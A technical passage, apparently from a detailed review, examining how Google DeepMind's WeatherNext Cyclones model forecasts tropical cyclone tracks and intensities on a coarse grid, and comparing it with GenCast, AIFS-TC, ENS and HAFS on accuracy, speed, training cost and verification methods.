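Alet and colleagues call the result surprising and say that fully investigating it was beyond the scope of their paper. They offer a partial explanation based on the 32 random numbers that the whole globe shares. With so few numbers, the network can't vary each place independently, so it has to get the spread right everywhere with a few patterns that cover the entire map. The team speculates that the easiest way to do this is to learn how the weather in different places really varies together. They say this provides some intuition but no guarantee.

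The limit on random numbers prevents the independent winds in the second row of the towns table, at least across a whole map. It doesn't prevent the pattern in the third row, because a single random number can make one town windy and the other calm. The shared parameters explain why that pattern is unlikely for neighbouring towns with similar weather. They make such towns respond alike unless the network learns an elaborate distinction between them, which wouldn't improve its score.

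This argument is convincing for neighbouring places but weaker for distant ones, where the input weather can be completely different. The pooled tests cover areas up to 3,828 km across, so WN-C also seems to handle links over fairly long distances. The published tests don't directly measure links between opposite sides of the globe.

The step-by-step design may also help keep the weather coherent. By day 5, most of the difference between two ensemble members has probably grown through repeated steps of the network, which has learned to change winds, pressures and temperatures together. *STIPP* (2026), a paper on a system that corrects weather forecasts for the French Alps, points out that making each state depend on the previous ones imposes a structure on such models. It treats the robustness of generative models that learn from marginal scores as an open question.

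The team could help separate these explanations by training small networks with 4, 32 and 1,000 random numbers, on single steps only, and repeating the pooled tests. If the preprint is right, coherence should get worse as the list gets longer. So far there is only indirect evidence from other models. According to *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, a 2026 model called U-Cast matches GenCast and ENS with a more conventional network and a plain CRPS loss. This suggests that such training can succeed without WN-C's particular design. But U-Cast uses a 1.5-degree grid, which has about 1/36 as many points as WN-C's and leaves out the fine detail that CRPS-trained models tend to get wrong.

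## How a 28-kilometre grid yields hurricane wind speeds

A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring that can fit inside one or two boxes of WN-C's grid. The network never receives those winds at full strength, yet its intensity forecasts are more accurate than those of HAFS, whose inner grid has about 200 times as many points per unit of area. WN-C can do this because it learned to use the whole weather pattern in and around a storm to estimate the wind speed that forecasters would enter in the best track, rather than reading the speed off the weather map.

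### Why coarse winds are too low

In an invented hurricane, the wind peaks at 120 knots, 20 km from the centre. Closer in, it falls steadily to zero at the centre, and farther out it weakens in inverse proportion to the square root of the distance from the centre. The wind is therefore 84 knots at 14 km and 83 knots at 42 km. Its average along the 28 km between those points is 99 knots, so a grid box of that width would underestimate the peak by 21 knots. Real analyses can underestimate it by more, because weather models are poor at representing features only one or two boxes wide.

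*3DTCR* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss for 2024 typhoons in the western North Pacific by comparing the highest wind on the map with the best track in 2,242 cases. ERA5 was 30 knots too low on average, and FuXi, a global AI model, was 33 knots too low. A physics simulation with a 3 km grid was only 9 knots too low. ERA5 and FuXi fell further short in stronger storms. ERA5 isn't a forecast, so forecast error can't explain its shortfall.

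Training is another cause. Many AI models learn by minimising squared error, which favours smooth compromises between possible futures, and training on long rollouts can make this worse. In *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a model similar to AIFS Single, ECMWF's AI model for single forecasts. One version learned only from single six-hour steps in ERA5. The other two went on to train on operational analyses, one with rollouts of up to 72 hours and one with single steps.

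The version trained with rollouts predicted tracks accurately but made storms far too weak. The version trained on operational analyses without rollouts kept most of the gain in track accuracy, and beyond 36 hours its central pressures were more accurate than those of ECMWF's physics model. Cyclone Mocha, which struck Myanmar in May 2023, is an extreme case. A day before landfall its central pressure was 944 hPa, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. The four-day forecast was 971 hPa with rollout training and 946 hPa without it. A coarse grid can therefore represent very low central pressure, even if it can't resolve the eyewall winds.

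WN-C also trains on rollouts, but the result may not apply to it because its CRPS training penalises compromise forecasts. The rollouts also include the storm outputs, so the model can learn to adjust them for a systematic weakness in the predicted maps.

### Inferring and resolving

A model resolves an eyewall if its grid is fine enough to represent the ring of strong winds, as the moving nest in HAFS does. WN-C infers the top wind speed in the ring without representing the ring itself. According to the *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that the first draft of the paper made it seem as if the model had learned to resolve fine detail, and asked the authors to drop a phrase about "fine-scale core dynamics". They removed it and now write that the system infers storm properties.

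The same referee found a gap in the argument. The draft blamed coarse analyses for the weak storms in other AI models, but WN-C uses coarse analyses too. The authors answered that the difference lies in how the wind speed is obtained. With the other models, a tracker takes the highest wind on the map near the storm,

w = max √(u² + v²)

where u and v are the eastward and northward wind at 10 metres. Any low bias in u and v passes straight into w. WN-C draws the wind speed from a learned distribution,

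w ~ p(w | X(t−1), X(t−2))

which can depend on every variable in the two input snapshots. Training compares w with the best track. If storms with 50 knots on the map usually have 85 knots in the record, the network can learn to predict 85.

A constant shortfall is therefore easy to correct, but ambiguity is harder because two storms with different eyewalls can look alike on a coarse map. If storms that looked the same had winds anywhere from 70 to 100 knots, no network could distinguish them, and at best it could produce an ensemble that covered the range.

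WN-C's intensity errors tend to be larger for stronger storms. The researchers found a correlation of about 0.38 to 0.50 between the size of the error and the storm's actual intensity, at lead times from one to seven days. They regard this as normal because the peaks of major hurricanes are harder to predict than the winds of weak storms.

### What a formula can recover

GenCast's weather maps have the same low bias, and Alet and colleagues tried to remove it with a simple formula. A storm's maximum wind is closely related to its central pressure, which a coarse map tends to represent better. Atkinson and Holliday published a widely used version of the relation in 1977:

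w = 6.7 × (1010 − p)^0.644

Here w is the wind speed in knots and p is the central pressure in hPa. For the two forecasts of Mocha, the relation gives 71 knots with rollout training and 98 knots without it. The team kept this type of relation but tuned its parameters to make GenCast's wind speeds as accurate as possible.

The team then compared the tuned winds with the raw ones, using 1,157 forecasts at a lead time of one day, falling to 211 at seven days. The formula considerably reduced the average error and the low bias. A referee had questioned whether the team should modify a competing model, and the team replied that raw GenCast would have been too easy to beat. Another referee suggested a newer relation, from 2017. The team didn't have time to test it but doubted that it would make GenCast better than HAFS.

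One number from the weather map is thus enough to recover part of the missing wind speed, but not to match WN-C, whose CRPS for intensity was less than half that of the corrected GenCast at many lead times. The two models also differ in their networks and training, so the gap doesn't isolate the benefit of the storm outputs.

### Two experiments on the storm records

Two further experiments, both on storms from 2023, come closer to separating the causes.

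| | Co-training | Storm outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | weather-only model and WN-C | WN-C and WN-C |
| How storms are read | TempestExtremes for both | TempestExtremes or WN-C's own tracker |
| Effect on position | small gain from 5.25 to 7 days | small gain at short lead times |
| Effect on intensity | negligible | consistent gain |

The co-training experiment tests whether learning from storm records improves the weather maps. It runs the same physics-based tracker on both models' maps, without using WN-C's storm outputs. Training on the storm records slightly improved the tracks late in the forecast but hardly changed the intensities, which the tracker derived from sea-level pressure. It also made no clear difference to the scores for ordinary weather variables.

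The second experiment is the comparison of trackers described earlier. Both trackers used the same forecasts, so the gain in intensity accuracy must come from the storm outputs and the tracker that uses them. TempestExtremes probably estimated wind from pressure again. If so, the storm outputs avoided the bias of the raw winds and were also more accurate than a pressure formula.

In its main tests, the team corrected each forecast with the latest observations of the storm. The team left this correction out of both experiments, so the gain in intensity doesn't depend on wind measurements at the start of the forecast.

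### The one-degree model

WN-C Mini uses a much coarser grid, with points about 111 km apart at the equator, so an entire eyewall can lie between them. The disc that holds a storm's wind speed during training covers about four points, compared with about 60 in the full model. The network is also smaller, with 16 transformer layers and 512 numbers at each node, and its training skipped the stage that introduces the weather on the finer grid.

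Alet and colleagues found that Mini was less accurate than WN-C, but its average errors for track, intensity and wind radii were mostly smaller than those of ENS, GenCast and HAFS. This is the best evidence that WN-C doesn't depend on faint traces of the eyewall in the 28 km data. Mini's 111 km map can hardly contain any, so much of the information probably lies in the broader storm and its surroundings.

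The test is less clean than the two experiments on the storm records, because the team corrected these forecasts with observed storm data. Some of Mini's accuracy in wind speed at short lead times comes from those observations. The correction should matter less after several days, when the storm has had time to change. Mini's excess spread at short lead times made its probabilities of rapid intensification less reliable.

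### Is joint training "critical"?

Since the storm outputs never influence the forecast weather, a referee asked why the team hadn't trained a good weather model first and then a separate network to read storms from its forecasts. The authors replied in the *Peer Review File* that "joint training is critical". They argued that a separate network would have fewer than 5,000 storms to learn from. In WN-C, the storm outputs can build on what the shared network has learned from terabytes of weather data, and training on the storm records can also improve the forecast weather.

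They added the experiments on co-training and storm outputs to support this claim, but neither experiment tests it. The co-training experiment measures only the benefit to the weather maps, which is small. In one reply they say that co-training "significantly reduces position error", in another that it "slightly improves" the tracks, and in the Supplementary Information they call the gain marginal but statistically significant. These descriptions are compatible if "significantly" has its statistical meaning. The paper reports a gain of about six hours at long lead times, so a seven-day forecast with co-training is about as accurate as a forecast for six and three-quarter days without it.

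Even this small gain could be partly due to chance. The significance test accounts for the choice of storms but not for differences between training runs, which produce slightly different models even when the design is the same. The team attributes the equally slight improvement in the weather scores to normal variation between runs.

The storm-output experiment shows the value of learning wind speeds from best tracks, but a separate network could learn from the same records. Alet and colleagues also cite the comparison with GenCast as evidence against two-step AI models, although GenCast's second step was a formula with a few tuned parameters. None of their published experiments compares WN-C with a separately trained network that derives storm data from forecast weather.

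Similarly, the team could extend stage 4 of the training, which changes only the storm output, until the scores stop improving. They could then compare the result with the full model to measure how much the storm predictions gain from changing the shared network.

Google DeepMind's researchers also give a practical reason for joint training, that one model is easier to maintain and develop than two. ECMWF's researchers, however, see an advantage in keeping the weather model and the storm correction separate, because different teams can then improve them in parallel.

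### A correction added afterwards

ECMWF and the University of Cambridge have tried that arrangement. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, left AIFS Single unchanged and trained a second system to predict the error in its storm intensities. The corrected wind speed is

w = w_AIFS + 0.6 × T + 0.4 × N

where T is the average correction from five sets of decision trees and N is the average from five convolutional neural networks. The trees use 112 quantities that describe the storm and its surroundings. The neural networks use 33 of these, together with the forecast weather around the storm at four pressure levels. Both learned from storms between 2016 and 2024, with double weight on rapid intensification.

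An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the system in a few hours under one scientist's direction. The agent tended to overcomplicate its solutions, and simplifying them didn't reduce their accuracy.

Allen and colleagues tested the system on 70 storms from 2025, against the live WN-C forecasts (FNV3) and the NHC's official forecasts. The average errors in wind speed, in knots, over lead times from 12 hours to seven days were:

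| | Raw AIFS | AIFS-TC | FNV3 | NHC official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All oceans | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | – |
| North Atlantic and East Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Rapid intensification in those two basins | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |

The differences between AIFS-TC, FNV3 and the official forecasts are not statistically significant. Average errors in central pressure were also similar, at 7.9 hPa for AIFS-TC and 7.8 hPa for FNV3. Raw AIFS had an average wind bias of −28.8 knots, almost as large as its average error, so nearly all its wind forecasts were too low. The correction reduced the bias to −1.9 knots, compared with −4.2 knots for FNV3. All the systems still greatly underestimated storm intensity during rapid intensification.

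The figures for rapid intensification are uncertain. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an error of about 23 knots for AIFS-TC, while the WeatherNext Cyclones paper gives 20.9 knots. Both values are well within the latter's 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 29 knots.

Some features of the comparison favour AIFS-TC. Its input includes the storm's observed track and intensity up to the start of the forecast, which WN-C's network doesn't receive. This probably helps most in the first days, and AIFS-TC had slightly smaller errors at short lead times, while FNV3 had slightly smaller errors at long ones. The main results also used positions and intensities that forecasters had revised after the event, but switching to real-time values raised the errors by at most 0.3 knots, so the revisions don't explain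 the result. FNV3 also used WN-C's older, less accurate tracker until late September.

AIFS-TC is also more limited, because it corrects only wind speed and pressure in a single forecast. It doesn't predict wind radii, improve the track or give probabilities. ECMWF plans to extend it to an ensemble.

Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that joint training is critical, at least for intensity. A separate system trained on only nine years of storms came close to WN-C's accuracy, even though it started from a weather model that made storms far too weak. The comparison doesn't rule out that joint training helps, because the two systems use different weather models and inputs. It also doesn't cover wind radii, which may be harder to learn from scarce records.

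### Other two-step methods

In *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*, Gomez, Poulain-Auzeau and colleagues (2025) found that even linear models could extract information about intensity from coarse AI weather forecasts beyond what the starting state already contained. Convolutional networks, which analyse spatial patterns, had no clear advantage over simpler neural networks. This suggests that at least some of the information can be extracted without analysing the storm's shape in detail.

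Other researchers use AI to restore the missing detail. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine FuXi's tracks with intensities from a diffusion model trained on physics simulations. Liu and colleagues reconstruct the storm's core on a 3 km grid, including the eye, the eyewall and the winds at several heights. Their method reduced FuXi's average wind bias by 61%, but still left storms about 13 knots too weak on average.

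Part of the remaining bias may come from the training target. Liu and colleagues' method learned from simulations whose winds were themselves 9 knots too low, whereas WN-C and AIFS-TC learned from recorded wind speeds. A detailed map of the eyewall is useful for studying a storm's structure, but its maximum wind can still be wrong.

### What the authors can't explain

Google DeepMind acknowledges that why a 28 km model is so accurate is an open research question, and the same question applies to its 111 km model. Alet and colleagues suggest that large-scale weather data contain more information about intensity than scientists had recognised. AIFS-TC supports this, because a different group found a similar amount of usable information in a different model's forecasts.

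That leaves open whether the information comes from the central pressure, the warmth of the core, the size of the circulation, the surrounding winds or some combination. AIFS-TC's developers could investigate this with little computation by retraining the decision trees, leaving out one group of the 112 quantities at a time, and measuring how much less accurate the forecasts become.

The paper also concludes that high resolution is "not essential" for accurate intensity forecasts. This applies to WN-C's own forecast steps, but WN-C starts from a coarser copy of an analysis made by an ECMWF physics model with a grid spacing of about 9 km. Some of the intensity signal in that copy may exist only because the finer model and its observations produced a realistic storm. Physics models also seem to provide information about intensity that WN-C lacks, since combining their forecasts with WN-C's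 gave better results than the physics models alone. At long lead times, the physics models' average was also more accurate than WN-C.

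## Why the model is so fast, and what the timings leave out

WN-C produces one 15-day forecast in about a minute on a single TPU v5p, one of Google's chips for running neural networks, according to Alet and colleagues. The network is fast because it takes very long time steps and finishes each one in a single pass. The minute covers only the network's own calculation, not the training, the physics-based analysis that every run starts from, or the hours that forecasters wait for that analysis.

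### Long steps on a coarse grid

In a physics model, the length of a step depends on the size of the grid boxes. If air crosses many boxes in one step, a simple calculation of the flow between neighbours becomes inaccurate or breaks down. The basic limit is

cΔt / Δx ≤ 1

where Δt is the length of the step, Δx is the grid spacing and c is the speed of the fastest motion. For a 250 km/h jet stream on a 9 km grid, this allows steps of about 130 seconds. Some atmospheric waves travel several times faster and would require even shorter ones.

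ECMWF's model avoids the strictest form of the limit. It traces the air at each grid point back to where it was at the start of the step, and it calculates the fastest waves with a method that stays stable over longer steps. On its 9 km grid, the model has run with steps of 450 seconds, so a 15-day forecast takes 2,880 steps, compared with 60 for WN-C.

Finer grids are expensive because they need more boxes and more steps. Halving the grid spacing doubles the number of boxes in both horizontal directions and roughly halves the longest possible step. With the same number of levels, the work W therefore grows as

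W ∝ 1 / Δx³

and halving the spacing multiplies it by about eight. By this rule, the upgrade of June 2023, which halved the grid spacing of ENS, made each member about eight times as expensive. Going from 9 km to 2 km over the whole globe would multiply the work by about 90.

The coarser grid explains only part of WN-C's speed advantage. By the same rule, a physics model with 28 km spacing would take about one-thirtieth as much computation as a 9 km model. But its steps would be only about 23 minutes long, so it would still take more than 900 of them.

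WN-C can take six-hour steps because it doesn't calculate how the air moves from box to box, so it has no stability limit that would require shorter steps on a finer grid. A version of WN-C with half the grid spacing would have four times as many grid points but could still take six-hour steps.

### What the chip does in one pass

Most of the computation in a pass is multiplying large tables of numbers. In a typical operation, the network multiplies the 768 numbers at each of the 40,962 mesh nodes by a 768 × 768 table of weights, which takes about 24 billion multiplications in all. A TPU has circuits built for this task and can load a block of weights once and use it for thousands of nodes.

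Physics models are harder to speed up in this way. They do many different calculations in each box, often with little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory. The processors also have to exchange values along the edges of their regions at every step, so they spend part of their time waiting for data.

The number of parameters gives a rough idea of how much computation a forecast takes. If nearly all of WN-C's 180 million parameters act once at each mesh node, a pass takes about 7 trillion multiplications and a 15-day forecast takes about 440 trillion. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between nodes in the attention layers and most of the computation on the latitude-longitude grid. At one minute per forecast, each pass takes about a second.

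### Why the gain over GenCast is eight and not twenty

GenCast also takes long steps on a 28 km grid, but each step needs about 40 passes. A 15-day forecast has 30 steps of 12 hours, so it takes around 1,200 passes.

| | ENS | GenCast | WN-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | 9 km | 28 km | 28 km |
| Vertical levels | 137 | 13 | 13 |
| Length of a step | 7.5 minutes | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Steps in 15 days | 2,880 | 30 | 60 |
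| Passes through a network | none | about 1,200 | 60 |

WN-C needs only a twentieth as many passes, yet according to the preprint by Alet and colleagues it is eight times faster. One of its passes must therefore take about 2.5 times as long as one of GenCast's:

(1,200 / 60) / 2.5 = 8

The main reason is the larger network, with about 3.2 times as many parameters. If the time per pass had grown in the same proportion, WN-C would be only about six times faster. The simpler messages between the grid and the mesh probably explain some of the difference. Some of the work in a pass, such as reading in the weather maps, also doesn't depend on the size of the network.

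The team thus gave up some speed for a larger network and shorter steps. The preprint's reduced version, with one network of GenCast's size and 12-hour steps, needed only 30 passes for a 15-day forecast. It should have been about 40 times faster than GenCast, and it was more accurate on most measures. So a single-pass design need not be less accurate than GenCast.

The design also makes it easier to train on longer forecasts. An eight-step rollout takes eight passes for each member, and training has to trace the errors back through all of them. A diffusion model that completed every step in the usual way would need about 320 passes.

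### From one member to a thousand

The members of an ensemble don't exchange information, so each can run on its own chip. Google DeepMind generates the 64 members behind the regular ensemble at the same time on 64 TPUs, which takes about a minute. It generates the 960 extra members of the large ensemble on 256 TPUs. Each TPU produces 3.75 members on average, so this part should take about four minutes.

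On a single TPU, the 64 members would take about an hour and all 1,024 would take 17 hours. In Hunt (2026), *Ask a Scientist*, Ferran Alet, one of the paper's lead authors, says that researchers can run the WeatherNext models on a single TPU instead of a building-sized supercomputer. This is true of an individual forecast or a small ensemble, but the large live ensemble relies on hundreds of chips. A referee thought the paper's abstract could mislead the many readers who lack such resources, because it mentioned ensembles of up to 1,000 members without naming the hardware. The authors then added this information.

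The *Peer Review File* also gives a longer time for the whole job, about 20 minutes on 256 chips to generate a 1,000-member ensemble and write the results to disk. It doesn't give separate times for calculation and storage, but there is a lot of data to store. At four bytes for each of its 5.2 billion weather values, one member takes up 21 gigabytes, and 1,024 members take up about 21 terabytes, roughly the size of the whole weather archive used in training. Anyone who needs only the storm forecasts could save the tracker's tables and discard most of the maps.

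WN-C Mini takes 20 to 25 seconds to produce a 15-day forecast on a TPU v4, an older chip. Its network is smaller than the full model's and its grid has about one-sixteenth as many points, so one might expect a larger gain in speed. The older chip is part of the reason the gain isn't larger, and a small network may also leave more of a chip's capacity unused.

A WN-C run takes the same amount of computing however many storms there are, because every run covers the whole globe. HAFS needs a fine grid around each storm, and according to the paper, limits on computing can prevent regional models from running for every storm. WN-C also produces a full 15-day forecast from each of the four daily starting times. ENS does this only at 00:00 and 12:00 UTC, and its storm forecasts from 06:00 and 18:00 stop after 6.25 days.

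### Why a comparison with ENS is difficult

When Google DeepMind introduced GenCast in December 2024, it wrote that an ensemble such as ENS takes hours on a supercomputer with tens of thousands of processors. Comparing that with one minute on one chip exaggerates the gain, because the minute is for a single member rather than an entire ensemble, and a TPU can do far more multiplications per second than an ordinary processor.

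ENS also has a finer resolution than WN-C and simulates clouds, soil moisture and the ocean below its surface, which WN-C doesn't predict. Someone who needs those details can't replace ENS with WN-C.

A forecaster who only wants to know a hurricane's track and strength benefits from the extra detail only if it improves those predictions. For this purpose it is reasonable to compare the complete systems, and WN-C clearly needs much less computing per forecast. The exact ratio depends on whether one measures time, electricity or money. A good test would measure the electricity each system uses for one member, with the physics model run on both its normal grid and a 28 km grid. The 28 km run would show how much of the saving comes from the neural network itself.

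### The cost of training

WN-C can make a forecast in a minute, but each of its four networks first needed about four days of training. According to the authors' replies to the referees, one network took 560 TPU-days on a mixture of v5p and v6e chips, so about 140 chips were running at a time. The four networks together took 2,240 TPU-days, or more than six years on one chip.

In the chip time used for training, WN-C could produce about 3.2 million 15-day forecasts, ignoring differences between the chips. The chip time that training adds to each forecast therefore depends on how many forecasts the model makes. The regular 64-member ensemble, run four times a day, would take almost 35 years to use as much chip time as the training. A 1,024-member ensemble run equally often would take a little over two years. Google is likely to replace the model long before 35 years, so training accounts for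 most of the chip time if only the regular ensemble is run.

The weather-only model in the preprint took less training, at about three days and 490 TPU-days per network. The 14% increase for WN-C may come from its extra outputs for storms and the extra training stage to prepare them. The storm records are tiny, so the amount of new data can't be the reason.

The total for the four networks also leaves out some of the computing used to develop the model. The team discarded one unstable network, tried ensembles of more than four networks, and trained other versions for its experiments, but didn't publish how much computing this took. One referee had asked for the hardware and training times partly because researchers need them to study the environmental effects of AI. The team's reply gives chip-days but not electricity use, so researchers can only roughly estimate those effects.

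The authors told the referees that it would be impractical for them to reproduce the work independently, because the training system depends on TPUs and is much larger than those of earlier models. Other researchers can run the released networks with modest resources, but few have the resources to retrain them from scratch.

### Waiting for the analysis

WN-C can't start until ECMWF has finished its analysis, which takes much longer than the forecast. The analysis for 06:00 UTC includes observations made as late as 09:00, and ECMWF then has to process the observations and run its assimilation.

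Alet and colleagues assume a total delay of six hours in their tests, so a forecast that starts from the 06:00 analysis is ready for use at 12:00. The minute the network takes to run is less than 0.3% of this delay. Even GenCast, which would take about eight minutes per member, would account for about 2%. A faster network would allow larger ensembles, but it would make the forecast available only slightly sooner.

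A referee asked how the model's use of ECMWF analyses fits with the word "timely" in the abstract. The authors replied that the word refers to how quickly the model generates a forecast. That is a fair description of the network, but forecasters also have to wait for the analyses before the model can run.

Speed matters when a physics forecast would just miss a deadline. For the 12:00 forecast cycle, a run that started at 06:00 has to arrive by about 12:30. The 06:00 ENS run arrives too late, so forecasters typically use the midnight run, which is already 12 hours old. WN-C starts from an analysis by the same centre but can finish in time, so a relatively small saving in computing time gives forecasters a starting state that is six hours newer.

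WN-C also doesn't remove the need for a supercomputer, because ECMWF needs one to produce the analyses. In the interview with Hunt, Alet says physics models are very good at describing the past and present, but AI is a better way to predict the future. A weather service that replaced its physics ensemble with WN-C would save the cost of running long physics forecasts, but someone would still have to pay for the observations and the assimilation.

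### Bringing an old forecast up to date

At 12:00, forecasters have a new estimate of a storm's position and strength, but the latest model run started at 06:00. They shift the older forecast to match the new estimate. Meteorologists call the original run a late forecast, because it arrives too late for the cycle in which it started, and the shifted version an early forecast, because it is ready when the next cycle begins.

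The first draft of the paper used the term "earlification" for this procedure. A referee found the word obscure and couldn't find it in earlier cyclone research, so the revised paper uses the more common "interpolation". The procedure is standard at the NHC and other centres. For WN-C, the new position and strength come from the TCVitals reports.

In its simplest form, the correction adds the same amount at every lead time. Let F(h) be the late forecast h hours after its start and O the newly observed value. The early forecast for h hours from now is

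E(h) = F(h + 6) + [O − F(6)]

The part in brackets is the error that the late forecast has already made. Suppose that a run from 06:00 puts a hurricane at 20.0°N, 60.0°W at 12:00, with winds of 80 knots. Forecasters then estimate that it is actually at 20.2°N, 60.2°W, with winds of 90 knots. The correction moves the whole track by 0.2 degrees to the north and 0.2 degrees to the west, a distance of about 30 km, and adds 10 knots to the wind:

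| Valid time | Late forecast | Early forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 today | 20.0°N, 60.0°W, 80 knots | 20.2°N, 60.2°W, 90 knots |
| 12:00 tomorrow | 22.0°N, 64.0°W, 95 knots | 22.2°N, 64.2°W, 105 knots |
| 12:00 in two days | 24.5°N, 67.5°W, 110 knots | 24.7°N, 67.7°W, 120 knots |

An early forecast uses a run that started six hours earlier, so its 24-hour values come from 30 hours into that run. Every early forecast is therefore six hours shorter than the run behind it. HAFS runs cover five and a quarter days, so its early forecasts cover exactly five days.

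The correction is particularly useful for WN-C's wind speeds, because the network never receives the official estimate of a storm's strength. If the network underestimates a compact hurricane's winds because the weather map is coarse, the correction fixes the error at the start of the forecast. The same 10-knot correction is less certain to be right two days later. If the storm was stronger than expected only because it intensified early, the original forecast for the later time could have been correct. A forecasting centre can allow for this by reducing the wind correction as the lead time increases.

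Shifting the track can also make a forecast inconsistent. If the new track crosses an island that the old one missed, the storm should weaken over land, but the correction doesn't update the predicted change in strength. The correction changes only the storm's row in the table, so the predicted winds and pressures around the storm still come from the older run.

For this reason, a referee insisted that the procedure isn't data assimilation, and the authors agreed that it only deals with the delay.

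The correction also affects how to interpret the tests. Early forecasts from different models all begin close to the same observed position and strength, so their errors in the first hours are a poor guide to how good the models are. Differences at longer lead times are more informative.

### The six hours credited to ENS

In their tests, Alet and colleagues treated ENS, like WN-C, as available after six hours, although forecasters usually wait 12 hours for it. ENS therefore started from newer data than it would in practice. The team concludes that the results understate WN-C's advantage under real deadlines.

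Alet told Hunt that meteorologists have historically gained about one day of forecast accuracy per decade. At that rate, a six-hour head start equals two and a half years of progress. The actual benefit to ENS is probably smaller, because correcting the forecast with the latest observations would have recovered part of the lost time.

Using the same delay was still sensible, because it separates the quality of the forecasts from their speed. It is also realistic for people without a strict deadline, such as an emergency planner looking a week ahead, who may be able to wait for the newer ENS run. For the NHC's regular forecasts, a test with the 12-hour delay would have been closer to what forecasters experience.

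### Starting a forecast every hour

Google introduced WeatherNext 3, a newer general weather model, in September 2026. According to the abstract of *WeatherNext 3*, models that start only from analyses can't use observations made after those analyses. WeatherNext 3 also takes in the latest images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and can photograph the same region repeatedly, so it can start a new forecast every hour.

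WN-C gets a new analysis every six hours. Between analyses, its only new information about a storm is the observed position and strength used in the correction. A satellite image could be more useful because it also covers the clouds around the storm, and the network could use it before calculating the forecast. The model could then adjust the surrounding weather as well as the storm's track. However, the image mainly shows the tops of the clouds and gives only indirect evidence of the winds and pressure below.

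Starting a forecast every hour would take 24 runs a day, six times as many as WN-C's four. A global physics ensemble would need a great deal of computing to do this, but it is practical if a run takes only minutes. A fast network is therefore more valuable when new data arrive every hour than when forecasters wait six hours for the next analysis.

WeatherNext 3 still relies on analyses. According to Google's *Benefits and limitations*, the WeatherNext models train on ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses, and training on weather stations only partly addresses the weaknesses of that data. The abstract reports improvements in precipitation, temperature and humidity, but these don't establish whether hourly satellite data also makes cyclone forecasts more accurate. To find out, researchers could compare storm forecasts from the same model with and without the latest satellite images, when the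 most recent analysis is already several hours old.

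## How the ensembles performed on real storms

Alet and colleagues tested WN-C on the tropical cyclones of 2023 and 2024 in every ocean. For 2025 they used only the North Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, because the records for other oceans were still provisional. The NHC also published an assessment of the 2025 season, in which the model appears as GDMI. In both sets of results, WN-C predicted storm tracks clearly better than the physics models. It also predicted intensity better in most comparisons, but HAFS was sometimes more accurate in forecasts four and five days ahead.

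### Which forecasts counted

The main comparisons follow the NHC's rules. A forecast counts only if the best track classifies the system as tropical or subtropical at that time and every model in the comparison predicts a storm. At least 30% of an ensemble's members must still predict the storm, and the ensemble's average position and wind speed are calculated from those members alone.

These rules give all the models the same cases. Without them, a model that lost track of difficult storms would get a misleadingly good average. But they also leave misses unpenalised. If one model predicts ten storms and another predicts only the five easiest, the comparison covers only those five. A referee objected in the *Peer Review File* that this favours "cautious" systems. The authors agreed in principle but pointed to their tests of storm and wind probabilities, in which a miss lowers the score. Those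 tests answer the objection for WN-C, ENS and GenCast, but they don't include HAFS.

Another comment was that the abstract mentioned forecasts up to 15 days ahead, although most of the evidence stopped at five. The authors replied that few cyclones last longer than seven days, HAFS forecasts stop after about five, and the ENS storm tracks end at ten. For days 11 to 15, the team therefore tested only the general weather forecasts, not the storm forecasts.

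Forecasts of the same storm tend to share the same errors, so the 700 forecasts contain much less information than they would if each covered a different storm. The team accounted for this in its significance tests by resampling whole cyclones 1,000 times.

### An average against a single run

Alet and colleagues compared HAFS, which makes one forecast at a time, with the average of WN-C's members. A referee called this unfair. The team acknowledges that an average has a systematic advantage because the members' random errors partly cancel. They defend the comparison because forecasters routinely use ensemble averages and the NHC scores those averages alongside single runs.

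A rough calculation indicates the size of the advantage. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the real storm behaves like one more member. If the members vary around their average with variance σ², the squared error of the average is about σ². The squared error of a single member is about 2σ², because both the member and the real storm deviate from the average. The typical errors then have the ratio

√(2σ²) / √σ² = √2 ≈ 1.41

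so averaging alone makes the error about 29% smaller. HAFS isn't a random member of an ensemble, so this figure is only a guide. Still, a lead over HAFS of much less than 29% could come from averaging rather than from a better model of the storm.

The referee asked for a comparison with individual WN-C members. The authors replied that the supplement contained one, but the published Supplementary Information contains only a justification for using averages. The missing comparison matters little to a forecaster who wants the best available number, because a full-resolution HAFS ensemble takes too much computing power to run.

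### More than a day gained

For tracks, the team measured progress by how far ahead a model can forecast before its average error reaches 300 km. In 2023 and 2024, WN-C reached that error about 27 hours later than ENS, and its track error was about 100 km smaller. ENS had improved by about 22 hours and 65 km between 2005–2014 and 2015–2024, so by this measure WN-C's lead amounts to more than a decade of progress in physics models.

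WN-C leads ENS by a similar margin on ordinary weather. Averaged over variables, levels and lead times in 2023, its forecasts were as accurate as ENS forecasts with lead times 26 hours shorter. Large-scale winds steer cyclones, so better forecasts of those winds should give better tracks. The similar gains suggest that better wind forecasts explain much of the improvement in tracks. An outdated version of ENS can't explain the improvement, because about three quarters of the storms in the global test came after ENS moved to its finer grid in June 2023.

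For intensity, the team compared WN-C with the Hurricane Weather Research and Forecasting model (HWRF), an older US hurricane model with a long record. WN-C's average error was about 4 knots smaller than HWRF's and reached 15 knots about 40 hours later in the forecast. HWRF had gained about 31 hours of lead time between 2009–2014 and 2019–2024.

HWRF is older than HAFS but is still a strong benchmark. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in the NHC's *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* that HWRF and HMON, another older model, were the best individual models for Atlantic intensity at most lead times over 2023–2025, ahead of both versions of HAFS.

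### Mixed results against HAFS

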